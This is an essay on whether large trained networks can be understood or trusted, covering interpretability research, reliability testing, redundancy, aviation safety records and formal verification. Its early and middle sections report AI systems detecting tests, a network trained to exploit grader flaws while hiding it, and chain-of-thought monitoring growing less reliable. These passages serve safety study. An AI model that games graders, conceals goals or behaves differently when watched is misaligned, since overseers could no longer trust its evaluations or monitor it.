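By the end of 2025, some leading researchers had stopped aiming for a complete explanation. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from reverse-engineering whole networks to specific safety problems on which they could measure progress. The journalist Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

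Nanda, who helped produce the complete explanation of the addition network, supports the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) with an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet sometimes detected that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour less reassuring. Anthropic's researchers wanted to see how it would behave when it did not detect a test, and adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity worked better than more complex methods. They did not need to know how the network detected tests.

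In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. It historically aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully, but now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that people often check what an AI system is doing by reading its written reasoning, and this check may become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude systems at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

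Some newer tools are designed to read unwritten steps directly. The Jacobian lens estimates which words the activity in a middle layer makes more likely later, averaged over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by sorting the activity into clusters and mostly discarding those that gave poor readings. On the Dallas prompt, one would hope to read "Texas" in a middle layer. This would show that the network had represented the state, but not how it arrived at that representation or what it did next.

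Interpretability has contributed to safety work in other ways. Anthropic researchers trained a network to exploit known flaws in an automatic grader while hiding that it was doing so. For example, the grader supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so when someone asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the network answered "Chocolate". Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the grader's flaws that was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, but in only one of 100 when they removed the dialogue format. The network also tended to end its poems with an extra verse about writing them. The chance that it would start such a verse fell from about 48% to 12% when the researchers suppressed the related features.

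This was easier than a real investigation because the researchers already knew about the hidden goal. It also showed how a simple explanation can mislead. Ordinary recipe features accounted for most of the network's inclination to recommend chocolate, so it seems to have learned this as a separate tendency, in addition to its general tendency to please the grader.

Real incidents are harder to explain. Lindsey writes that his team has put significant effort into finding out why Claude systems misbehaved, including in the UK security test of Mythos 5. After that test, it remained in dispute why newer systems behaved better.

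Critics worry that researchers will settle for tools that work without anyone knowing why. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that teams which compare every method against simple testing will keep whatever improves a score, whether or not it helps them understand the network. That seems right, but it matters more for some purposes than others. A monitor that catches most dangerous plans is useful even if nobody can explain the plans, just as a smoke alarm is useful to someone who does not know what is burning. A tool like this would be much less useful to a court that wanted to know why a particular car braked.

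### How far understanding has got

Researchers have fully explained how a one-layer network does one kind of sum. They have nearly complete explanations of how networks trained specially to be readable, with up to tens of millions of non-zero weights, do a few simple tasks. They have found the main steps behind some answers from a commercial network such as Haiku. No one has fully explained how any large network in ordinary use works.

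Knowing more about a network's mechanisms has helped researchers predict its behaviour in a few cases, most clearly in the bracket experiment. For large networks, they still rely mainly on tests to predict behaviour.

Individual weights have no design reasons behind them in a network of any size. The nearest substitute is an explanation of why training produced them, and the addition network offers some hope of finding one. It first memorised its examples, and only much later did it suddenly begin to get new sums right, a pattern researchers call grokking. Stein and Raidl list grokking among the surprises of training that researchers have struggled to explain. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the trigonometric method, they could see it forming gradually in the weights well before the network's scores on new sums jumped. Nobody has followed the training of a large network in comparable detail.

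To settle how far a large network can be explained, researchers could choose an important behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests, and describe how they think the network produces it. Programmers who had never seen the network would then write an ordinary program from the description and use it to replace the parts it describes. If the network still refused the same requests, including disguised ones that nobody had used in writing the description, it would be hard to deny that people understood the mechanism. Researchers would have to repeat this for several behaviours, and again after retraining, before anyone could say that large networks were explainable in general.

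Failure would be harder to interpret, since a better method might succeed later. But if researchers kept adding features and the error nodes hardly shrank, or if every working description was nearly as long as the list of weights, that would support the possibility, which Gao and colleagues themselves raise, that capable networks do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

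## Whether testing and experience can replace understanding

Nobody can yet explain a large trained network well enough to predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation, so people who want to use one for a dangerous job have to rely mostly on its record in tests or in service. Simple arithmetic limits how much such a record can prove.

### How long a test has to run

In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out the limits of testing for NASA. They start with the chance, p, that a program fails on any one input. If the program receives K inputs an hour, it fails on average r = Kp times an hour, and the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is

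(1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ e^(−rt)

Suppose testers see no failures and want to be 95% confident that the true rate is below r. They need a test so long that a program failing at rate r would have had only a 5% chance of getting through it:

e^(−rt) = 0.05, so t = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

Engineers need about 3,000 hours of testing to show that a machine fails less than once in 1,000 hours. That takes four months with one machine or less than a fortnight with ten. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours of testing, which is more than 340,000 years for one machine and 34 years for 10,000 copies running day and night.

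That assumes nothing goes wrong. If the machine fails once, the testers need about 4.7/r hours in total for the same confidence. Repairing the fault creates a new program, and the repair may have introduced another fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that only another long run without failures can rule this out. Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In their data from one command and control system, the program became 3.6 times as reliable between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. A study of some large programs found that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

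Littlewood and Strigini also ask what people should believe if they know only that a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, this gives the 50–50 rule that Bloomfield and Rushby apply to airliners. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another million is about 0.1%. Anyone who is more confident than this must have other evidence, and for very reliable machines nearly all the confidence has to come from that evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that testers who want to expect a million hours without failure after a 1,000-hour test must more or less expect them before the test starts.

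Simulation can greatly speed up tests of programs that rarely receive input. Butler and Finelli consider a program that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to find a failure at that rate within about 16 days. If it receives ten inputs a second, as flight controls do, they would need more than a million years. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and acknowledged that cheap computers had made much longer tests feasible. But testers then had to worry more about whether the simulator was realistic and whether the software that checked the program's outputs was correct.

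### Spare parts that fail together

Engineers can reach very low failure rates without such long tests by adding spare parts, a technique they call redundancy. Suppose each of two parts has a 0.0001 chance of failing during a flight. If the failures are independent, the chance that both parts fail is

0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

or one flight in 100 million. Engineers can check each part with about 30,000 trial flights, whereas they would need 300 million to check the pair directly.

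If 1% of each part's failures have a cause that also disables the other part, the chance of losing both is about 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001, a hundred times higher than if the failures were independent. If engineers then make each part ten times as reliable, independent double failures become a hundred times rarer, but those with a common cause become only ten times rarer.

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes several common-cause failures. In June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying into volcanic ash. The engines restarted when the aircraft sank below the cloud. The industry had considered the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. In 1989, an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the fragments cut all three hydraulic systems that moved the controls.

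The loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 is a closer parallel to a trained network. The guidance computer and its identical backup shut down within a fraction of a second of each other, because both produced a number too large for them to handle. Similarly, a second copy of a braking network protects a car against a broken chip but not against a shadow that the network mistakes for an obstacle, because both copies will make the same mistake.

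### Twenty-seven programs for one job

An obvious remedy is to have different people write the backups. If three teams write separate versions of a program and the machine acts on the majority answer, one team's mistake does no harm. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

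Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor by checking a set of radar points against 15 conditions, most of them geometric. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

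Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed about 700 times in a million tests. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), at least two programs would have failed together on about 127 tests if the failures had been independent. This actually happened on 1,255 tests, and eight programs failed at once on two of those.

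Some of the shared mistakes were about geometry. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, which can be done by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and zero if it lies at the end, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had already helped them to correct. Shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and in the program written by the student with the most professional experience of such systems.

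The experiment used one fairly small program, and most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson concluded only that backups written separately may still be worth having, but that nobody should calculate their reliability as if they failed independently.

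A recent repetition by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), supports this. They gave the same specification to AI coding agents based on 23 different trained networks, and had each agent write the program in three languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, against an expected 115. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

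Voting still removed about two thirds of the failures. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three that voted failed 131 times. If the failures had been independent, a group of three would have failed less than once, and voting would have removed more than 99.9% of the failures. The 48 programs form 1,128 pairs, so 115 shared failures would come to about 0.1 per pair, or 0.3 for the three pairs in a group.

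An experiment like this can show that failures are not independent, but it can't show that they are independent enough for an airliner. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, the chance of any two programs failing together in a given hour would be about one in ten billion. If the real chance were one in ten million, testers could run the programs for a century and most likely never see two fail together.

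### Whether a test resembles use

All these calculations assume that the machine meets the same conditions in testing as in service. *Epistemological Chicken* (Downer, 2009) shows how hard this is to arrange even for a fairly simple danger, a bird flying into a jet engine.

Engineers bolt an aircraft engine to an outdoor stand, run it at its maximum climbing speed and fire a dead four-pound bird into it from a cannon, or an eight-pound bird if the engine is very large. They also fire eight birds weighing a pound and a half each in quick succession, and then sixteen weighing three ounces each. The engine fails if it catches fire, if pieces of blade break through its casing or if the engineers can't shut it down afterwards. With the smaller birds, it also fails if it loses more than a quarter of its power.

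Critics dispute almost every detail of these tests. The testers often use chickens, which are cheap but rarely struck by aircraft. When a jet engine sucked in a cormorant in 2004, the airline said the damage was heavy because cormorants are meatier and have more bones than other birds. Sixteen small birds may also be too few, since one aircraft left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas. The tests Downer describes included no flocks of large birds. In January 2009, Canada geese disabled the engines of US Airways Flight 1549 shortly after take-off from New York, and the pilots had to land it on the Hudson River.

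Philosophers call this the problem of relevance. A test always differs from real use in countless ways, and engineers have to judge which differences matter. They are usually right, and Downer accepts that aircraft engines routinely ingest birds without trouble. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a test has left out something important hardly matters for most purposes. But with that much doubt, the test can't support a claim that an engine will fail only once in a billion hours.

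Engineers who test an engine against bird strikes at least know that the bird's weight and speed matter, but they often don't know which properties of an input affect a trained network. Bengio and colleagues also report that the most capable networks increasingly distinguish tests from real use, a problem that doesn't arise with engines.

A network's ability to detect tests does no harm if it doesn't change how the network behaves. But if the network behaves differently when it detects a test, researchers can learn little from tests about how it behaves in use, however long they test it. They therefore need to compare its behaviour with and without the suspicion that it is being tested, as Anthropic tried to do by altering Claude Sonnet's internal activity.

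### Why airliners do better than their tests

Before a new airliner carries passengers, its makers have to show that each critical system will fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, argues that nobody can know this from tests and engineering models. The paradox is that the predictions still mostly match the accident records after airlines have flown thousands of aircraft of the same type for decades.

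His solution is that regulators rely mainly on the records of earlier aircraft, whatever the paperwork suggests. A new airliner differs so little from its predecessors that the regulator can check the changes and assume that the rest will perform about as well as before. Manufacturers are wary of anything untried. They waited until military aircraft had used computerised flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them in airliners, even though both save weight and therefore fuel. (Some aviation engineers did regard the switch to composites as radical, so this part of his case is less tidy than it sounds.)

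Experience also makes aircraft safer. Investigators may search the ocean floor for years to find the cause of one crash, and what they learn is often very specific, such as how cracks linked up between the rivets of the Aloha aircraft. That lesson is useful only if later aircraft have similar rivets. If manufacturers designed every aircraft from scratch, they would lose most of what accidents had taught them.

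Downer's test case is Concorde, which had an unusual wing, new alloys and a cruising speed about twice that of other airliners. It crashed once in 27 years, but only 14 aircraft entered service and they made only about 50,000 flights. Downer cites an estimate that someone who took a random airline flight every day would need 19,000 years to reach an even chance of dying in a crash. That works out at about one chance in ten million per flight. If Concorde had been that safe, the chance of any fatal crash in 50,000 flights would have been about one in 200. One crash is not much evidence and could have been bad luck, but it is more likely that Concorde was less safe than other airliners.

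Downer argues that nuclear engineers cannot use the same method because they have built too few reactors and made them too different from one another. About 400 commercial reactors were operating in 2011. Even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, they would not have accumulated enough hours to show the reliability that regulators require. Reactors also come in several basic types, each with several generations, and builders adapt individual plants to local earthquake and flood risks. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts often said that those accidents had little bearing on other designs. Downer replies that, by the same reasoning, a reactor's years of safe operation have little bearing on other designs either.

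He doesn't deny that reactor builders learn from experience. They are unlikely to put all the backup generators underground again, for instance. But they have to rely on tests and engineering models much more than aircraft makers do, so a false assumption in a model is more likely to go unnoticed until it causes an accident.

Downer's explanation of the paradox is convincing, though he perhaps gives analysis too little credit, since somebody has to judge whether a change is small. The Boeing 737 had been in service for decades when Boeing added a flight-control function to the 737 MAX that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two of the new aircraft crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019. The safety record of earlier 737s was no guide to how the added function would behave. Littlewood and Strigini had warned in 1993 that strengthening one part of a structure can shift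 the strain to another part not designed to bear it.

### Trained networks in service

A trained network can gain experience far faster than an aircraft. Suppose a network answers a billion requests a day, and nobody reports a serious failure in three days. By the 3/r rule, people could be 95% confident that fewer than one request in a billion leads to such a failure.

But this counts only the failures that somebody notices. An air crash is hard to miss, whereas a patient who gets bad medical advice may never find out. If people notice one failure in 100, supporting the same claim takes 100 times as many requests, or 300 days instead of three. It's hard to know what share they notice, because nobody has a record of the failures they miss.

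When AI systems carry out long tasks, developers commonly have another AI system check their actions and written reasoning for signs of trouble. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new systems before their release, several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. If the monitor misses more problems, a clean record is weaker evidence that the system behaved well.

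In 300 days the developer may also have replaced the network. Littlewood and Strigini offer a rough way to judge how much a series of successes says about the next version. Suppose a method has produced n products, all of which met their safety target, and people have no other information. The chance that the next one will meet it is then

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Ten good versions in a row give a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that the next will be good. That would be reassuring for a spelling checker, but not for a system that might cause a disaster. This estimate also assumes that the new version resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody had a good measure of how similar two programs are, and the similarity of two networks is no easier to measure when retraining may have changed every weight. If the old versions did no harm mainly because they could do little,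 their record is a poor guide to a more capable successor.

Developers can at least run the old and new networks on the same recorded inputs and examine every case where they disagree. A car company with ten million recorded road scenes could check whether retraining had made its braking network worse on any of them. A good result would justify applying part of the old network's track record to the new one, but the comparison would not reveal a new fault that appears only in scenes nobody has recorded.

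The conditions of use can change even if the network doesn't. Suppose a fleet has driven 300 million miles in a dry city without a fatal crash, but only 1% of those miles were on wet roads. Those three million miles support a claim of less than one fatal crash per million miles on wet roads. If the company then moves the cars to a rainy city, most of the 300 million miles are no longer relevant.

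Every car in the fleet tests the same network, so the miles add up much faster than they could for any human driver. Developers who correct a fault can also send the correction to every car overnight, while airlines may need months to modify their aircraft. But the cars also share the same faults. If a city introduces a new type of road sign that the network misreads, thousands of cars may misread it on the same morning. The correction may also do harm. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large programs reach a point where the next correction is as likely to make them worse as better.

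### What record would be enough

Driverless cars are probably the best case for the view that experience can replace understanding. Serious crashes are easy to notice, the cars record what happened, and human drivers provide a comparison. Suppose that human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate. To show with 95% confidence that its network had a lower rate, a company would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash, or about 470 million with one. A fleet of 6,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover 300 million miles in a year.

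The company can therefore reach the goal, provided that it doesn't change the network. If it installs a new one every six months, the fleet will drive only 150 million miles on each version. To show that the cars were ten times as safe as human drivers, the same fleet would have to drive for ten years without a fatal crash, and by Diess's estimate even that level of safety might not satisfy the German public.

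Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can learn about them sooner, but estimating deaths from injuries would be risky. Among human drivers, the two rise and fall together to some extent because speeding and drunkenness cause both. A network might avoid nearly all the minor collisions that people have and still fail to recognise a person lying in the road.

To build a sufficient record for a car, the company would first make a claim, such as fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles on city streets in daylight and rain. It would then need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, including enough in rain to support the claim there too. All of those miles should be driven by the same network, or by versions whose differences the company has checked scene by scene. Somebody outside the company should count the crashes. If the cars move to another city or the company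 retrains the network, the company should have to show how much of the record still applies.

The first cars will have no such record, and somebody has to accept the risk of collecting one. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society could openly set a lower standard for the early years and treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk. That seems more honest than claiming a precision the evidence can't support. The company can reduce the risk by starting with a few cars at low speeds.

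This approach won't work where a single failure would be a catastrophe, because nobody can let such failures happen to count them. A safer course is to rely less on the software. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, British guidelines for nuclear plants told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in every 10,000 times the plant needed it. Engineers can test for that failure rate with about 30,000 realistic emergencies, but they need separate safety equipment to provide the rest of the protection.

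## What an explanation costs

When testing doesn't give people enough confidence in a machine, they can try to understand it better. How much work this takes depends on what they want explained. An investigator may want to know why one car braked on a particular bend. A regulator may want to know when cars of that type brake at shadows, including on roads that nobody has driven yet. An engineer may want to account for everything the braking system can do. Explaining one event usually takes the least work and explaining the whole machine the most, but a programmer can read a short program in an afternoon, while a single crash at sea can take years to explain.

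Some of the money pays for things that serve many explanations, such as flight recorders, laboratories and proof software. If these cost F and each explanation then costs another c, the average cost of n explanations is

F/n + c

A hypothetical laboratory might cost $10 million to build and $50,000 per investigation. Its first explanation would then cost just over $10 million, but its first hundred would average $150,000 each. A car manufacturer may need enough explanations to reach that average, but an injured driver needs only one.

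### Evidence at the bottom of the sea

On 2 September 1998, Swissair Flight 111 crashed off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada spent four and a half years and about 57 million Canadian dollars explaining the crash. Its investigators recovered about 98% of the aircraft by weight and rebuilt the front of the fuselage from the fragments. They concluded that a fire had started above the ceiling near the cockpit, most likely with an electrical arc, and had spread along the flammable covering of the insulation blankets. Regulators ordered airlines to replace the blankets even though investigators never established for certain which wire had started the fire.

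After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, searchers took 23 months and spent tens of millions of euros to find the flight recorders, nearly four kilometres down. Within a month of recovering them, French investigators published the main sequence of events. The speed readings had become unreliable, the autopilot had disconnected, and the aircraft had stalled and stayed stalled until it hit the water. The final report took another year.

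Much of the money in both cases went on recovering evidence. The developer of a trained network can keep the equivalent evidence intact for the price of storage, by saving every input and the old weights. The expensive part is interpreting that evidence afterwards.

Taxpayers paid for most of the Canadian investigation, and Airbus and Air France paid for part of the Atlantic search. Both inquiries published their findings, so other airlines could use them for free. A company that explains a fault in its own network has less reason to share what it learned.

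### Twenty person-years for one kernel

For software, engineers can go further than an investigation and use formal verification, a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program meets its specification. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls how other programs use the computer's memory and processor. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe writing an abstract specification of the kernel and proving that its C code always follows it. The proof implies that the kernel never crashes, provided that the proof's assumptions hold.

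Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, reports that the proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 lines of proof for each line it covered. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives a ratio of eight to one for CompCert, a verified compiler that translates C into machine code.

Designing, writing and verifying seL4 took about 25 person-years, including about 20 for the proof. According to Lin (2026), in *Paper Notes*, about 11 person-years of the proof work were specific to this kernel. The other nine went mostly into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and the team expected the proof of a similar kernel to take about six person-years.

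Such figures are easy to misuse. One article claimed that verified software costs about 25 times as much to develop as software with no checking. On the seL4 mailing list, a contributor who knew the project did not know where the factor came from. The most likely guess was that somebody had compared the 25 person-years with an old remark that one person could write a small kernel in a year.

If a person-year costs $200,000 (an invented but plausible figure), the seL4 proof cost $4 million, or about $530 per verified line. By common estimates, a modern car contains around 100 million lines of code. Verifying all of them at the same rate would cost about $53 billion, and probably more, because the parts of a large program can affect each other in more ways. For most of the history of software, then, manufacturers had a good economic reason to leave nearly all of their code unverified.

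### Proofs by the million lines

That reason is becoming weaker. In July 2025 the blockchain company Category Labs still needed four person-weeks to prove one main property of its design, that every transaction the system accepts can pay its fee. The company's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* notes that AI agents were much less useful for such work then. That December, Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) forecast that AI would transform the economics of verification. An AI system that writes proofs can make any number of mistakes, because a small, trusted program checks every step and rejects bad proofs, and the AI system can then try again.

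The forecast came true within a year. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs share. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), such proofs had previously taken experts years, which made them impractical for most real projects.

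Programmers had already written fuzz tests for these libraries. A fuzz test feeds a library odd inputs and checks whether it crashes. Anthropic turned 239 of the test programs into theorems, each stating that the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. Claude wrote the proofs, sometimes after fixing a bug it had found in the library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

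*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) reports 180 million lines of proofs, 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts their length at a billion lines, so the two papers may be counting different things. But the projects proved different kinds of property. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires in every situation, whereas a library proven never to crash may still give wrong answers.

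Google DeepMind has used AI to prove more demanding properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). One is forward secrecy, which means roughly that someone who steals today's keys cannot use them to read yesterday's messages. The AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the unmodified machine code. Nobody has to read those lines, but people do have to trust about 26,000 others, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves.

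The amount of human work is therefore becoming fixed, rather than growing with the number of tasks. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes how people wrote one program that generated the specification for each task, after which AI systems could complete any number of tasks without further human checking. Theorem reports that this was 350 times as fast as verifying by hand. The tasks were translations from one proof language to another. They suit the method unusually well because, unlike most other jobs, they all have the same convenient specification, that the translation must mean the same as the original.

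### What a proof leaves out

Suppose a program has to return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the answer be zero or more. A program that always returns 0 meets the specification, and a computer will verify the proof that it does. But for the list 5, 3, 7, the program returns 0 when the correct answer is 7.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examines how much "verified" means when AI systems write both the program and the proof. The study repeated an earlier team's method with Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of simple programming tasks, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 programs. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs stated what the result had to be, and only 1.9% referred to a separately defined specification. For the rest, the verifier had checked such things as whether the program would finish. The earlier team's instructions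 had not asked for more, so this mainly shows that the 99.1% figure is a poor summary of the results. A statement written directly into the program can also be good without referring to a separate specification.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own method, which forces every proof to refer to a specification. Between 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. Many of these failures probably occurred because the specification missed part of what the user wanted, though some may have had other causes.

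Writing good specifications takes human time. The company Succinct tried using Claude to formalise a piece of cryptography, and its *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the trusted definitions were harder to write than the proofs. Staff spent most of their time revising Claude's definitions until a human auditor could read them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that specification is now the bottleneck. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells help with writing specifications, but Succinct's experience supports their claim.

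A proof also depends on assumptions about the machine. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the computer were all correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues' *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* describes the team's later proof that the machine code behaves as the C code specifies, which removed the need to trust the compiler. More mathematics cannot remove the hardware assumption. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could flip bits in some memory chips by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows, which no ordinary mathematical description of memory allows. The 123 library proofs describe a program that does one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor running Linux, but most servers use other processors and do many things at once.

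Engineers could prove that the hand-written braking controller always brakes below its 1.5-second threshold, but not that the radar reports the right distance or that 1.5 seconds was a sensible choice. For a network that works from camera images, it is hard even to state what should be proved. A proof that it always brakes for pedestrians would need a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, and if engineers could write one, the company would have little need to train a network.

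### The price of reading a network

Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that it took people a few hours to understand the circuits its tools revealed, even for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues succeeded with only about one prompt in four, so if every attempt takes three hours, each success takes about 12 hours. That is little work compared with an air crash investigation, but it yields only part of the explanation of one answer.

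Building the tools takes a lot of computing before they can explain anything. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 networks. Training them took about 15% of the computing used to train the version of Gemma 2 with nine billion weights, and the team stored more than 20 million gigabytes of the networks' activity. Outside researchers got the autoencoders for free, but a company that retrains its network every few weeks may have to repeat much of this work each time. Training readable networks like those of Gao and colleagues takes far more computing still.

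Labelling features has become very cheap. Researchers at the non-profit group EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that AI systems could label 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small language network, and score the labels, for about $1,300 with an openly available network or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At $1,300, each label costs less than a tenth of a cent. At the same rates, labelling and scoring the 30 million features in a transcoder like the one Ameisen and colleagues built for Haiku would cost between $26,000 and $170,000.

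AI systems could presumably take over the hours of reading as well, but the effort needed for a reliable explanation may not fall as fast as it has for a proof. Proofs became easier to produce because a small program can reject every bad one. No such program can check the claim that a feature represents Texas, and experiments on the network can confirm only parts of an explanation. Even if AI systems produce a thousand plausible explanations an hour, people will still have to decide which ones to believe.

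### How short a proof can be

One way around this is to turn the explanation of a network into a proof that a computer can check. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on a very small network in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They measured the length of each proof in arithmetic operations. Separately, they measured how much understanding each proof used by counting the numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour in full, with fewer numbers meaning better understanding.

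The network takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its accuracy, which takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and requires no understanding of how the network works.

The researchers then worked out that the network gives more attention to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so a 50 gets roughly 40 times as much as a 47. The network then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

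This knowledge shortens the proof. The network copies a blend of the numbers it attends to, weighted by attention. The researchers could therefore show that the network must get the input 17, 50, 5, 23 right if it gets the answer right when the list contains only 50, 23 and 17, in any combination, and also when it contains only 50, 23 and 5. They needed to check only lists with at most three different numbers, so the work grows with 64³, about 262,000, instead of 64⁴.

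An even shorter proof avoids checking each small number separately. If 50 is the largest number, the proof groups everything well below 50 and assumes that each number in the group does as much harm as the worst one could.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check lists of at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95% |
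| Treat small numbers as a group | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70% |

These are averages over 151 networks trained on the same task. The network is right 99.9% of the time whichever proof one uses. The shorter proofs guarantee less because they assume the worst about everything they leave out, so the gap between 99.9% and 70% shows how much the explanation has missed. Better reasoning can narrow this gap. A cruder version of the 70% proof guarantees only 35%, because it lets the same input number take different values in different parts of a sum, which can never happen.

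Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the network. Among proofs of the same length, those based on a more accurate explanation of the network gave better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to grade explanations found by any other method, because this rewards both accuracy and simplicity. A vague or wrong explanation leads to a long proof or a weak guarantee, even if it sounds convincing.

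The method has not yet worked on anything like a commercial network, and Gross and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it soon will. Every explanation leaves small errors that look like noise. The proof has to assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way, even if in practice they mostly cancel out. As an invented example, suppose a network has 20 layers and the explanation of each is off by up to 10%. In the worst case the errors multiply to 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7 times the true value, which makes the guarantee worthless. If the errors go up and down at random, the total is typically off by only about 45%. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors cancel. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases, which would be easier to prove but would not cover the rare failures that matter most in an airliner.

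A short proof is also of little use when the problem is small. A computer can check every input to Nanda and colleagues' addition network almost instantly, so someone who wants only a guarantee of its performance doesn't need to understand the trigonometry it uses. Understanding a network saves computation when there are too many inputs to try, as with camera images.

### What complexity theory rules out

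Nobody can build a tool that explains every program with little effort. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if the answer to a question about behaviour is yes for some programs and no for others, no program can answer that question correctly for all programs.

A similar argument shows that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever brake without cause. If such a checker existed, an engineer could take any program P that has nothing to do with brakes and write a new program that runs P and then brakes without cause. The new program would brake if and only if P finished, so the checker would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P.

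Rice's theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a limited number of states, so a checker could in principle go through them all, but the number multiplies with each added part, as it does with each on–off switch in a large program. Computer scientists call this state explosion.

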